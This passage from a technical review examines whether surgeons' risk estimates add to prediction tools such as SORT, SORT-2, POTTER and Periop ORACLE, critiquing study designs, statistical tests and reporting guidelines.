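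Each clinician works in both arms of such a trial, so a few unusually good forecasters cannot skew the result. But clinicians may learn from the model. The ORACLE display lists the facts that contributed most to each prediction, and a clinician who sees the same facts every day may start to give them more weight in unaided cases too. That would shrink the difference between the arms. Randomising clinicians avoids this problem, but the number of clinicians limits the trial's statistical power.

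Periop ORACLE sits inside a larger live trial, TECTONICS, which measures death, delirium, respiratory failure and kidney injury. TECTONICS tests the telemedicine service as a whole, so if patients do better, it may be because a second clinician was watching. Live trials also have to be very large. *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System* gives a 30-day mortality of 1% to 5% after inpatient surgery. At 2%, a trial would need about 17,300 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.6%.

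### A test for information that the model lacks

To test whether clinicians have private information, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, compare patients whose recorded data are identical. The test has five steps:

1. Pair patients who have the same value for every input that the model receives.
2. Count the errors in the clinicians' real decisions.
3. In each pair, swap the two decisions with a probability of one half, then count the errors again.
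4. Repeat the swapping many times.
5. Compare the real error count with the swapped ones. If clinicians used nothing beyond the recorded inputs, their real decisions should do no better than the swapped ones.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments at three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated the physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which they defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. They compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score with nine inputs.

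The score alone was more accurate than the physicians. They admitted 86% of patients, although only 42% had an adverse outcome, and their decisions were correct in 55% of cases. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 was correct in 66%. The rule admitted 97% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, and the physicians admitted 99%.

The swaps gave a different result. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of identical patients, physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. The physicians had admitted that patient in 42 of the 44 pairs. None of 1,000 rounds of random swapping produced a result as good (p < 0.001). The physicians may have done better because they ask about blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

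Identical patients become scarce as the number of inputs grows. Even with nine inputs, 2,893 of these patients fell into 669 groups, most of them with only a handful of members. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore relax the requirement. They group patients who may differ on paper but whom no available model can usefully tell apart:

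1. Choose the class of models that the hospital could realistically use. The researchers chose decision trees that ask up to three questions in a row.
2. In one set of patients, form groups within which no model in that class can predict who will have the outcome. Formally, |Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within each group for every model f, where f(X) is the model's prediction, Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance.
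3. In new patients, check within each group whether the clinician's judgement Ŷ still varies with the outcome, so that Cov(Y, Ŷ) differs from zero.
4. Where it does, use the judgement to adjust the prediction for that group. Elsewhere, use the group's average risk.

Adjusting the prediction with a simple linear regression lowers the average squared error in a group by Cov(Y, Ŷ)²/Var(Ŷ). Because Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)². The guaranteed reduction relative to the best model in the class is smaller by up to 2α, because the groups are only approximately indistinguishable.

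The method formed seven groups using data from 2,893 of the bleeding patients, and the researchers tested it on the other 724. Physicians' decisions were still associated with outcomes within groups, especially in one. But using the decisions in every group reduced the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. The paper gives a separate confidence interval for each figure, but an interval for the difference would have been more informative because both figures come from the same 724 patients.

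Surgeons' judgement can be clearly informative and still barely change the overall error. In an invented example, 1,000 patients all have a predicted risk of death of 5%, and surgeons are worried about 100 of them. Of those 100, 15 die, compared with 35 of the other 900, so the death rate is almost four times as high in the group that worried the surgeons. Yet replacing the 5% prediction with the correct risks of 15% and 3.9% for the two groups reduces the Brier score only from 0.0475 to 0.0464.

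Using physicians' judgement selectively may work better than using it everywhere. Alur and colleagues left the decision to physicians only in the group of patients where their judgement helped most, and applied a fixed rule to each of the other groups. These rules decided 86% of cases. Among patients who had no adverse outcome, the share admitted unnecessarily fell from 77.0% to 53.6%. However, the policy identified 97.4% of patients who did have an adverse outcome, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines.

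The two tests support claims of different strength. If judgement predicts outcomes among patients with identical inputs, no algorithm trained on those inputs could replace it. If it does so only within the groups from the later method, a more complex model using the same inputs might still capture what the judgement adds. Alur and colleagues point out in the earlier paper that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient for complementarity, because someone still has to find a way to use the information.

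### Scoring a combined model on its own data

Adding an input to a formula never worsens its fit to the patients used to build it, even if the input is a column of random numbers. A combined model can therefore seem to beat SORT even when the surgeons' estimates are worthless. Scoring the model on patients who were not used to fit it, as was done with the 724 bleeding patients, avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which divides the patients into groups and scores the formula on each group after fitting it to the others.

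Fitting the combination also recalibrates the original model to local patients, which gives the combination an unfair advantage even when it is tested on new patients. In New Zealand, where SORT greatly overestimated risk, a regression on SORT and the surgeon's estimate would have corrected most of that error even if the surgeon had guessed at random. A fair test compares the combination with SORT after recalibration on the same patients. Recalibration affects the Brier score, calibration and net benefit, but hardly changes the AUROC.

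### Written cases

Studies of how surgeons use a model's advice often rely on written case summaries, or vignettes, because these let many surgeons judge the same patient. A vignette usually contains much the same facts as the model's inputs. It leaves out the patient's appearance, the conversation and the feel of the abdomen, which provide most of the information that a surgeon has and the model lacks.

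This can bias the results in two directions. Surgeons who have nothing to add to the model's prediction cannot produce complementarity, so vignette studies may miss a benefit that would exist at the bedside. But surgeons who know less also gain more from advice, so vignette studies may exaggerate augmentation. Periop ORACLE has a milder version of the problem, because its clinicians can read the real patient's full record but work away from the operating theatre. Several told the researchers that they prepare for bedside care in much the same way.

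A radiology study gives a rough idea of what experts can add without seeing the patient. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting collapsed lung tissue in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But in the 148 cases where all eight algorithms detected the condition, the radiologists correctly ruled it out in 19% to 48% of the patients who did not have it. They also missed it in 7% to 27% of the patients who did.

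The researchers call this a lower bound on what radiologists can contribute, because the radiologists saw only the image. Two features of the study make this less certain. It took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, which may have favoured human readers. It also compared the radiologists with the algorithms' yes-or-no answers. Those answers were all yes in this group, so they could not distinguish between the patients, though the algorithms' underlying probabilities might have.

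### Few deaths and few surgeons

Even a trial with thousands of patients may include few deaths. Fritz and colleagues calculated that 4,500 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.84. If 2% of patients die, 4,500 cases would include about 90 deaths, or 45 in each arm. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.86 estimated from 45 deaths has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.79 to 0.93. The 80% estimate therefore looks optimistic, although the true chance depends on how widely the predictions are spread.

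The difference of 0.03 between the aided surgeons and the model in the opening example would be much harder to detect. Researchers are more likely to detect it if they score all the estimates on the same patients, so that chance differences in who died affect all the scores alike. They can also study a common complication, although the result may not hold for death.

A study's precision depends on the number of surgeons as well as the number of patients. Suppose 30 surgeons each judge 50 patients, and half the surgeons see the model's advice. The 1,500 judgements are not independent, because some surgeons consistently predict better than others. If differences between surgeons account for 5% of the variation in accuracy, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The study then has the precision of about 435 independent judgements, and an analysis that ignores this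 will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

Clustering is less of a problem when each surgeon works in both arms, as in Periop ORACLE, but it still matters because some clinicians may benefit from a model much more than others. A result from a few enthusiasts may not hold for their colleagues. The ORACLE protocol describes no adjustment for clustering by clinician.

### Patients who were turned down

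Studies have no surgical outcomes for patients who were turned down for an operation. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes (the "labels") are available. In the bleeding study, researchers could see whether discharged patients came back or died. This reduced the problem, but surgery has no close equivalent.

Leaving out patients whose surgeons declined to operate can distort the comparison between a hybrid and a model. Suppose a model gives 30 patients a 5% risk of death, but their surgeons find them too frail for surgery. If 15 of them would have died after an operation, the surgeons judged the risk much better than the model did, but these patients are left out of the study. A formula fitted to the remaining patients will give the surgeon's judgement too little weight for deciding whether to operate, even if it gives the right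 weight for deciding who needs a critical care bed afterwards.

Researchers can reduce the problem by recording an estimate for every patient referred for surgery and following all of them. They could then predict death within 90 days, whether or not the patient has an operation, because this can be observed for everyone. This outcome differs from death after surgery, so the model would have to be rebuilt to predict it.

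### Care that changes because of the estimate

Care prompted by a correct warning can also bias the comparison between surgeons and a model. Suppose surgeons estimate that each of 100 patients has a 20% risk of death, and a model estimates 10%. The surgeons' estimate is correct for ordinary care, but their concern leads them to book critical care beds, which halves the risk. Ten patients die, so the model appears to have been right.

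The bias makes the surgeons' estimates look less accurate than they were, because those estimates influenced care and the model's did not. A regression combining the two would give no weight to the surgeons' worries in such cases. If the hospital then followed the regression and stopped booking the beds, 20 patients would die instead of 10.

Alur and colleagues limit their method to problems in which the prediction does not affect the outcome. They argue that triage qualifies, because a physician's decision does not change how ill the patient is at that moment. But their outcome included urgent treatment in hospital, which patients could receive only if they were admitted or came back. A discharged patient whose bleeding stopped at home counted as a correct discharge, even if specialists would have treated the same bleeding on a ward. This may explain some of the physicians' 42 correct choices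 out of 44. The problem is limited because gastrointestinal specialists, not the emergency physicians, usually decided who needed treatment.

### What the reporting guidelines cover

Three reporting guidelines apply to different stages of this research. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test a prediction model, so it suits combined models fitted to clinicians' recorded estimates. DECIDE-AI covers small, early evaluations of a decision aid in live use, and CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials.

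Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) address most of the statistical threats in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*. They say that the data used to test a model should share no patients with the data used to build it. In their checklist, they ask researchers to justify the sample size and report the number of outcome events, which exposes a study with few deaths. Researchers should also report the treatments patients received and the eligibility criteria, which should show whether a study included only patients who had surgery. The checklist also covers how accuracy varied between clusters, but its examples are hospitals and countries, so researchers could easily overlook variation between surgeons. If an input requires subjective interpretation, as a surgeon's estimate does, researchers should describe the people who supplied it.

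DECIDE-AI deals more with how people use the system. According to the checklist reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should describe current practice, the intended users and the system's place in the care pathway. The checklist also suggests giving the numbers of users and patients in the abstract, which helps readers judge whether a result depends on a few clinicians. DECIDE-AI does not cover vignette studies because it concerns live use.

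According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, trial reports that follow the CONSORT-AI guideline should describe how people interacted with the system, what skills they needed and what happened when it made errors. Fritz and colleagues plan to study the effect of errors by comparing aided and unaided clinicians separately in cases that the model got right and wrong. If the model misclassified 15% of the patients who died and 15% of those who survived, 4,500 cases would include about 660 false alarms and only 14 missed deaths. The trial could therefore provide much more evidence about the harm from false alarms than about the harm from false reassurance.

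Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI sets out what studies should report and does not prescribe how to test a model. Researchers could complete its checklist for a combined model without testing how well the clinicians predict outcomes on their own.

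## Feeding the clinician's estimate into the model

Some medical scores already include the clinician's opinion. Yang, Mullan and colleagues point out in their review that the Wells score, which doctors use when they suspect a blood clot in the lung, gives a lot of weight to the doctor's gut feeling. In surgery, researchers have mostly used regression to combine a clinician's estimate with a risk tool. This improved the ranking of patients by risk in a study of 17,845 patients, but a study of 216 patients found no improvement.

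### SNAP-2: EPICCS

The larger study, by Wong and colleagues, is SNAP-2: EPICCS (the second Sprint National Anaesthesia Project, on critical care after surgery). It enrolled adults at 274 public hospitals (245 in the UK, 21 in Australia and 8 in New Zealand) who were expected to stay at least one night after a procedure, excluding obstetric cases. An ethics waiver allowed the researchers to include patients without asking for consent, so the sample was not limited to people who volunteer for research. Two earlier studies of surgical risk had enrolled only 27% and 68% of the patients they screened.

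To test unaided judgement, Wong and colleagues kept only the patients whose teams had chosen one of the six risk bands using clinical judgement, ASA class or both. This left 17,845 patients, of whom 188 died. (The paper's text gives 21,325 for this analysis, but that total includes obstetric patients. The abstract also says that 88.7% of teams used judgement alone, which is really the share that used judgement at all.)

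The researchers first compared three published tools on all 22,631 patients. The AUROC was 0.90 for SORT, 0.89 for P-POSSUM (which also needs blood results) and 0.85 for the Surgical Risk Scale. SORT's lead over P-POSSUM could have been due to chance, but SORT was also the best calibrated, so they combined it with the teams' estimates.

In the 17,845 patients, the AUROC was 0.886 for clinicians' judgement alone (95% confidence interval 0.858 to 0.914), 0.900 for SORT alone (0.877 to 0.923) and 0.920 for the combination (0.899 to 0.940). Although these intervals overlap, the combination ranked the same patients significantly better than judgement (p < 0.001) and SORT (p = 0.021). The two were therefore complementary, although the combination correctly ranked only two more pairs in every 100 than SORT did.

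Wong and colleagues fitted and tested the combined model on the same patients, so they corrected its AUROC by bootstrapping. They refitted the model to 1,000 random resamples of the data, estimated how much testing on the same patients inflates the AUROC, and subtracted that amount. With 188 deaths and only six coefficients besides the starting value, the inflation was probably small. The correction does not measure how well the model would work in other hospitals.

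Part of the gain over judgement may come from the width of the bands. Teams put many patients in the same band, and the AUROC counts a tied pair as half right. SORT breaks these ties, but teams might also have broken some of them correctly if they had given exact percentages. The gain over SORT is therefore better evidence that judgement contains information SORT lacks.

The other measures are harder to interpret. The combination had an NRI of 0.130 against judgement alone, mostly because it gave lower estimates for patients who survived. The teams had overestimated risk, so simply recalibrating their estimates could have produced some of this improvement. Replacing judgement with SORT gave an NRI of 0.073, which was not significant.

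The combination also had a higher net benefit than SORT at almost every risk threshold, but Wong and colleagues seem to have compared it with the published version of SORT, not one recalibrated to the same data. The AUROC is therefore the clearest evidence of a gain, because recalibration hardly changes it.

The combination ranked patients well in every specialty, with an AUROC ranging from 0.87 in heart and chest surgery to 0.95 in gynaecology and urology. It was well calibrated except in vascular surgery.

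Wong and colleagues note that few patients died, that all the hospitals were in high-income countries, and that the study did not test frailty assessments or exercise tests. Teams were also not blinded, so some may have been influenced by a risk score even when they reported using only judgement. The researchers believe they ruled this out because teams that had openly used a tool had an AUROC of 0.88, about the same as in the main group. That comparison shows that teams with a tool were no better at ranking their patients, but the other teams' estimates could still have been influenced by a score.

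### How much weight the equation gives to judgement

The published equation is:

ln(R/(1 − R)) = −6.403 + 0.04028 × (SORT risk in %) + (coefficient for the team's band)

R is the combined risk of death. Suppose SORT gives a patient a 5% risk and the team chooses the 5.1–10% band. The total is −6.403 + 0.201 + 3.074 = −3.128, so the odds of death are about 0.044 and the combined risk is 4.2%. The table gives the result for each band, along with the SORT risk at which the combined risk reaches 5%, the Royal College of Surgeons' threshold for calling a patient high-risk.

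| Team's estimate | Coefficient | Combined risk if SORT gives 5% | SORT risk needed for a combined risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 1–2.5% | 1.487 | 0.9% | 49% |
| 2.6–5% | 2.365 | 2.1% | 27% |
| 5.1–10% | 3.074 | 4.2% | 9.5% |
| 10.1–50% | 4.156 | 11.4% | Always above 5% |
| Over 50% | 5.028 | 23.6% | Always above 5% |

The team's estimate largely determines the combined risk. If the team chooses "under 1%", SORT has to predict an 86% risk before the equation classes the patient as high-risk. If the team chooses "10.1–50%", the combined risk is at least 9.6%, however low the SORT estimate.

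SORT had a slightly higher AUROC than clinicians' judgement, so the imbalance between them in the combined equation does not show that judgement is far more informative. Some of the imbalance arises because the equation adds the same small amount to the total for each percentage point of SORT risk. The median SORT risk was 0.4% among survivors and 8.9% among patients who died. According to SORT, a patient at 8.9% has about 24 times the odds of death of a patient at 0.4%, but in the combined equation the same difference multiplies the odds by only 1.4.

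Entering SORT's estimate as log odds, the scale on which SORT adds up risk factors, would preserve these large differences between low-risk patients. The weights might then be more even, and the predictions might improve. The team's bands don't have this problem because the regression gives each one its own coefficient. SORT alone still determines how patients rank within a band.

The combined risk can also be lower than both estimates. In the example, SORT gives 5%, the team estimates at least 5.1%, and the equation gives 4.2%. This is reasonable for the patients in the study, because both SORT and the clinicians tended to overestimate their risk. At a hospital where SORT is accurate or underestimates risk, the same correction could make the combined estimate less accurate.

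### Using the equation elsewhere

The coefficients reflect how these teams used the six bands in 2017. At a hospital where clinicians put ordinary patients in the 5.1–10% band, the equation would overestimate risk. The coefficients are also based on estimates made by teams. Surgeons estimating alone have often ranked patients' risk less accurately than these teams did, so their estimates may deserve less weight.

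Wong and colleagues planned to add the combined model to the free SORT website, where clinicians would enter their own estimate. Seeing the SORT result first may influence the band they choose, and the equation will then count some of the same evidence twice. The original regression could allow for some overlap, for instance because teams and SORT both used ASA class, but not for the effect of having just read the SORT estimate, because the researchers had left out patients whose teams reported using a risk tool.

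Clinicians using the website also know that their answer will change the result, whereas in the study it did not feed into any score. A surgeon who wants a critical care bed for a patient could choose a higher band. A hospital could check for these problems by recording its own clinicians' estimates and comparing them with outcomes. Yang, Mullan and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep such records, as a heart surgery programme for American veterans does.

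The combined model, now called SORT-2, has had at least one test in new patients, in a study of 537 leg amputations led by Gwilym. In their review, Yang, Mullan and colleagues report that SORT-2 had a C-statistic of 0.77, better than the original SORT (0.72) but slightly worse than the consultants (0.79). About 54 patients died and the review gives no confidence intervals, so the difference of 0.02 between SORT-2 and the consultants could easily be due to chance.

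SORT-2 had the best calibration of the three, predicting 85% as many deaths as occurred. The consultants overestimated mortality and SORT underestimated it, so their errors partly cancelled out. In SNAP-2, both had overestimated it. The good average calibration may therefore be partly due to luck, especially because vascular surgery was the specialty in which the original combined model was poorly calibrated.

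The bands may also explain why SORT-2 did not match the consultants' ranking. The consultants gave percentages, but SORT-2 uses only the band each estimate falls in, so it treats 12% the same as 45%. The consultants' average estimate was about 18%, so many patients probably fell in that same 10.1–50% band.

### The Boston studies

The American College of Surgeons calculator lets surgeons raise its estimate. According to Wong and colleagues, the developers based this adjustment on 80 surgeons' ratings of 10 written cases. In *Quantifying the Prognostic Value of Preoperative Surgeon Intuition* (2023), an episode of the podcast The Operative Word, surgical resident Jayson Marwaha explains that the adjustment raises the predicted risk by one standard deviation. He calls this somewhat arbitrary and wanted to know whether data could provide a better one.

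He and his colleagues tested this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and published the results in *Quantifying the Prognostic Value of Preoperative Surgeon Intuition* (2023). Just before an operation, the surgeon received a text message asking whether the patient's risk of complications or death was lower than average, average or higher than average for that procedure. The researchers collected answers for 216 patients. The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023) reports that 45.4% of the answers were "average", 40.3% "higher" and 14.4% "lower".

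They then built three models to predict any complication within 30 days. The AUROC was 0.70 (0.63 to 0.78) using only the surgeon's answer, 0.83 (0.80 to 0.85) using only clinical data, and 0.83 (0.77 to 0.89) using both. Marwaha and colleagues conclude that adding intuition did not improve prediction. On the podcast, Marwaha says this suggests that the College calculator's adjustment has little or no statistical value.

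That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison put the combined model at a disadvantage. The researchers had clinical data for 9,182 patients, but they could use only the 216 with a surgeon's answer to work out how to combine the two sources. About 52 of those 216 had a complication. To avoid overfitting, the researchers used lasso regression, which drops inputs that contribute little. Gabriel Brat, the study's senior author, notes on the podcast that lasso may discard one of two inputs that contain equivalent information.

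The combined model thus matched the clinical model even though it was trained on few patients and used only some of the clinical inputs. It would have been fairer to calculate each patient's risk with the large clinical model and then add the surgeon's answer, as Wong and colleagues did with SORT. The combined model would then have had to learn the weights of only two inputs from the 216 patients.

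The question also differed from the one in SNAP-2. A surgeon could answer "average" both for a patient having a small hernia repair and for one having emergency bowel surgery, although the second is in much more danger. The answers alone therefore could not rank patients well across procedures. They could still have improved a model that included the procedure, but they distinguished only three levels of risk.

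A later study led by Margaret Berrigan, a co-author of the first, covered 286 patients of 11 surgeons in general, vascular and plastic surgery. Yang, Mullan and colleagues report in their review that surgeons had a C-statistic of 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) and a new statistical model had 0.84 (0.78 to 0.88), almost the same as in the first study. The complication rate was 27%. These figures strengthen the evidence that such models rank patients better than surgeons do. The review gives no result for a combined model, so it remains unclear whether adding surgeons' estimates could improve the models.

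### The five combined models in the review

Yang, Mullan and colleagues found five studies that combined surgeons' predictions with a tool. The table gives the C-statistics from their review.

| Study | Patients | Outcome | Surgeons | Tool | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of a torn aorta | 161 | Death | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Leg amputation | 537 | Death | 0.79 (consultants), 0.70 (trainees) | 0.72 | 0.77 |
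| First Boston study | 216 | Any complication | 0.72 (consultants), 0.56 (trainees) | 0.83 | 0.86 (consultants), 0.87 (trainees) |
| Abdominal surgery | 1,013 | Any complication | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Heart or chest surgery, written cases | 25 | Major cardiovascular event | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In the first study, by Wu and colleagues, the combination did better than either the surgeons or the tool alone. But only about 16 patients died, and the confidence intervals are nearly the same: 0.59 to 0.83 for the surgeons, 0.63 to 0.85 for the tool and 0.64 to 0.88 for the combination. These results are compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss.

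The amputation study is the test of SORT-2 described above. A hospital where consultants make the estimates would not have ranked patients by risk any more accurately by using the equation.

The figures for the Boston study come from separate combined models for consultants and trainees. The review counts the study as one in which combining helped, although the paper's overall result showed no gain.

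The trainees' result is especially weak evidence for intuition. Their predictions alone had a C-statistic of 0.56, which is close to guessing, yet adding them to the clinical data supposedly raised the model's C-statistic from 0.83 to 0.87 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.97). More likely, the trainees' subgroup was small, and either its patients happened to be easier to rank or the model fitted them too closely. Marwaha also says on the podcast that the combined model did not outperform clinical data alone even when it used only consultants' answers.

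In Woodfield, Pettigrew and Plank's study of abdominal surgery, combining the clinician's estimate with the tool improved on the tool alone by 0.01. Yang, Mullan and colleagues note that the researchers optimised the combined model on the same patients they used to test it. Overfitting alone could produce an improvement of that size.

In the last study, by Ishikita and colleagues, the combined model did no better than the single surgeon. The confidence interval for the tool was 0.58 to 0.96, and there were so few patients that moving one or two in the ranking could change which predictor came first.

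The combined model had a higher C-statistic than both of its components in the aortic and abdominal studies, but in the Boston study only when the subgroup results are used. None of these results is strong evidence of complementarity. Yang, Mullan and colleagues calculate that the combined models were on average 0.04 better than the tools, but a simple average gives the 25-patient study as much weight as the one with 1,013. Leaving out the 25-patient study and using the overall Boston result reduces the average gain to 0.02, the same as in SNAP-2.

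### Why the results differ

Combining should help most when the clinician and the model are about equally accurate. In the earlier weighted-average example, the clinician's errors were one and a half times as large as the model's, and the best combination reduced error variance by 8%. If their errors had been the same size, the reduction would have been 30%. The six studies with combined models can be ordered by the difference in accuracy between the clinician and the model.

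| Study | Difference between clinicians and tool | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP-2 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Torn aorta | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 25 written cases | 0.06 | 0 |
| Leg amputation (consultants) | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Abdominal surgery | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| First Boston study (overall result) | 0.13 | 0 |

The gains are largest where the difference is smallest, as the theory predicts. But six studies are too few to establish a pattern, and in every study except SNAP-2 the gain could be due to chance.

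Sample size alone could explain the Boston result. SNAP-2 had 188 deaths, and its gain of 0.02 over SORT was only moderately significant. With about 52 events, as in the Boston study, the uncertainty would be roughly twice as large. By this rough estimate, a study like the Boston one would have less than a one in four chance of detecting a gain of 0.02, so the Boston result does not contradict SNAP-2.

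The coarseness of the clinician's scale is a less convincing explanation. A three-level scale discards information, and the Boston surgeons used only two of the levels in most cases. But surgeons in the abdominal study marked risk on a continuous line, and the combination still gained almost nothing. The wide bands may have limited SORT-2's performance in the amputation study, but a finer scale would not help much if the model already contained the surgeon's information.

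The outcome being predicted may matter more, because surgeons usually predict death better than complications and so have more to add to a model of mortality. Two of the three studies of death found a gain, while both studies of "any complication" found little or none. But surgeons were also much less accurate than the tool in both complication studies, so this explanation is hard to separate from the first. Researchers could separate the two by asking the same surgeons to predict both outcomes and using equally accurate tools for each.

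The patient information already included in the tool could matter as much as the tool's accuracy. SORT has only six inputs, so a clinician can easily know something about the patient that it leaves out. Wong and colleagues suggest that the teams in their study considered frailty, the severity of other illnesses, social circumstances, patients' motivation and the expected difficulty of the operation. The Boston model drew on a registry with far more clinical detail, which may have included some of this information.

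If so, clinicians' judgement may have added to SORT partly by supplying ordinary medical facts. In SNAP-2, 6.0% of patients with heart failure and 8.0% of those with cirrhosis died, compared with 1.4% overall. SORT has no input for either condition, although both may affect the ASA class. A team that raised its estimate because of heart failure would improve on SORT, but so would a model that included heart failure as an input.

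Clinicians may therefore not improve a large machine-learning model by as much as they improved SORT. Of the six studies, only the one with 25 written cases used what Yang, Mullan and colleagues class as an AI tool. The SNAP-2 data, which Wong and colleagues published with their paper, could help to test this because they include each patient's other illnesses. Researchers could add those illnesses to SORT, refit the model, and see how much the clinical team's estimate still improves it.

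## Showing the model's estimate to the clinician

SORT-2 gives the clinician's opinion a fixed weight. If a hospital shows clinicians the model's estimate instead, each clinician decides how far to follow it for each patient. In four studies of surgical risk, clinicians who saw a model's estimates usually predicted somewhat better than those who did not, but in the largest study the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the four gives good evidence that clinicians with a model predict better than the model alone.

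### The POTTER experiment

*Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (2023) compares POTTER, the smartphone calculator built from decision trees, with surgeons who used it and surgeons who did not. The researchers followed 150 emergency surgery patients at a large referral hospital for 30 days and wrote a summary of each patient's condition on arrival. They then randomised 30 surgeons, 15 to predict the outcomes from the summaries alone and 15 to do so after using POTTER. The table shows the AUROC for each outcome.

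| Outcome | Unaided surgeons | Aided surgeons | POTTER alone | Change with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.880 | +0.029 |
| Bleeding that required transfusion | 0.735 | 0.811 | 0.832 | +0.076 |
| Pneumonia | 0.753 | 0.803 | 0.837 | +0.050 |
| Ventilator dependence | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.928 | +0.001 |
| Septic shock | 0.820 | 0.712 | 0.816 | −0.108 |

Seeing POTTER's predictions improved surgeons' judgement for death, bleeding and pneumonia, but POTTER alone ranked patients better than the aided surgeons did for all five outcomes.

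For those three outcomes, the aided surgeons closed between 60% and 78% of the gap between unaided surgeons and POTTER. That is roughly the result to expect from people who move most of the way towards a better forecast and have little to add to it. These surgeons had little to add because they never saw the patients.

POTTER also ranked patients by their risk of ventilator dependence much better than the unaided surgeons did, yet the surgeons who used it did no better than the unaided ones. Those who used it may have trusted their own judgement more on this outcome. They would have some reason to do so at the bedside, since the surgeons in Huckaby and colleagues' study predicted long periods on a ventilator better than they predicted death or kidney failure.

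The result for septic shock is harder to explain, because the aided surgeons did worse than both the unaided surgeons and POTTER. Combining two rankings of similar quality usually gives one at least about as good, so using POTTER's estimates should not have caused the lower score. The two groups of surgeons may have interpreted the outcome differently, with one predicting shock that was already developing on arrival and the other shock that began after surgery. If few patients had septic shock, misjudging a handful of them could also have lowered the score considerably.

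Chance could also account for some of the gains, because different surgeons made the aided and unaided predictions. If individual surgeons' AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.05, the averages of two random groups of 15 would often differ by about 0.02 even if POTTER had no effect. The gain for death was only 0.029. The small number of patients adds uncertainty, as it did in Huckaby and colleagues' study.

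The researchers conclude that POTTER improved "the individual surgeons' risk prediction". The study design doesn't fully support this conclusion, because no surgeon made predictions both with and without POTTER. The conclusion also doesn't account for septic shock.

The AUROC also cannot show whether POTTER made surgeons less likely to overestimate the risk of death, which may be its most useful effect.

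### Asking the same clinicians twice

Two smaller studies compared clinicians' predictions before and after they saw a model's. One was a pilot study of MySurgeryRisk by Brennan and colleagues (2019). Kingwell (2020), in *Predicting complications after spinal surgery*, reports that 20 physicians assessed the risk of six complications in 150 cases before and after using the tool. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 and the physicians' initial AUROC from 0.47 to 0.69, except for cardiovascular complications. After using the tool, the physicians improved their assessments of acute kidney injury by 12% and of intensive care admission by 16%.

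The physicians had a lot of room to improve, since an AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The pilot was not randomised, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the cases a second time. Kingwell mentions gains for only two of the six complications.

Kingwell's own study is informative because its model was weak. He trained it on records of 893 patients who had spinal surgery at the Ottawa Hospital, and it predicted complications with an AUROC of only 0.60. He then wrote 30 case summaries and asked 17 staff surgeons, fellows and residents whether each patient would have a complication. Two weeks later, 14 of them assessed the same cases again, this time with the model's yes-or-no predictions. The accuracy of those 14 rose from 49.1% without the model to 54.8% with it (p = 0.024). The model alone was right in 16 of the 30 cases (53.3%).

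This is technically complementarity, but the margin is tiny. The 14 participants got 230 of their 420 aided answers right, and would have got 224 right by copying the model every time. The p-value is for the improvement over unaided answers, and it was calculated as if the answers were independent, although they came from 14 people judging the same 30 cases.

The participants' accuracy improved by almost 6 percentage points, which is more than the model's accuracy can easily explain. Someone who copies the model in randomly chosen cases can expect to gain at most the difference between its accuracy and their own, which was about 4 points here. The participants may have recognised when the model was right, or a second look or luck may have helped. Kingwell doubts that they could tell good advice from bad. Most of those who improved despite wrong advice had predicted poorly the first time,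 so he thinks they probably moved back towards the average.

| Cases | Participants who improved | Participants who got worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cases with correct advice | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 14 cases with wrong advice | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All 30 cases | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The model's advice made participants' answers more accurate in one case and less accurate in another. One summary described an 82-year-old woman with high blood pressure who was due to have a planned operation to relieve pressure on the nerves in her lower back. At first, 29% of participants expected a complication. This rose to 64% after they saw that the model predicted one, which was correct. For a 58-year-old smoker having a similar operation with a spinal fusion, the model wrongly predicted no complication, and the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 29%.

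When a surgeon and a model disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right. Switching to the model's answer therefore helps only if the model is right in more than half of the cases where the surgeon switches. A model can meet this condition despite poor overall accuracy, provided the surgeon's is no better. The same model would have lowered the accuracy of surgeons who were right 70% of the time and followed it indiscriminately.

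Median accuracy rose with the model's help among residents and fellows but did not change among staff surgeons. Only five staff surgeons completed both rounds, so this is weak evidence that trainees benefit more. Participants also agreed with each other more in the second round. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people beyond what chance would produce, rose from 0.22 to 0.34, although the first figure includes three people who later dropped out. Even if a model adds little accuracy, it may make a patient's estimate depend less on which surgeon they see.

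### Periop ORACLE

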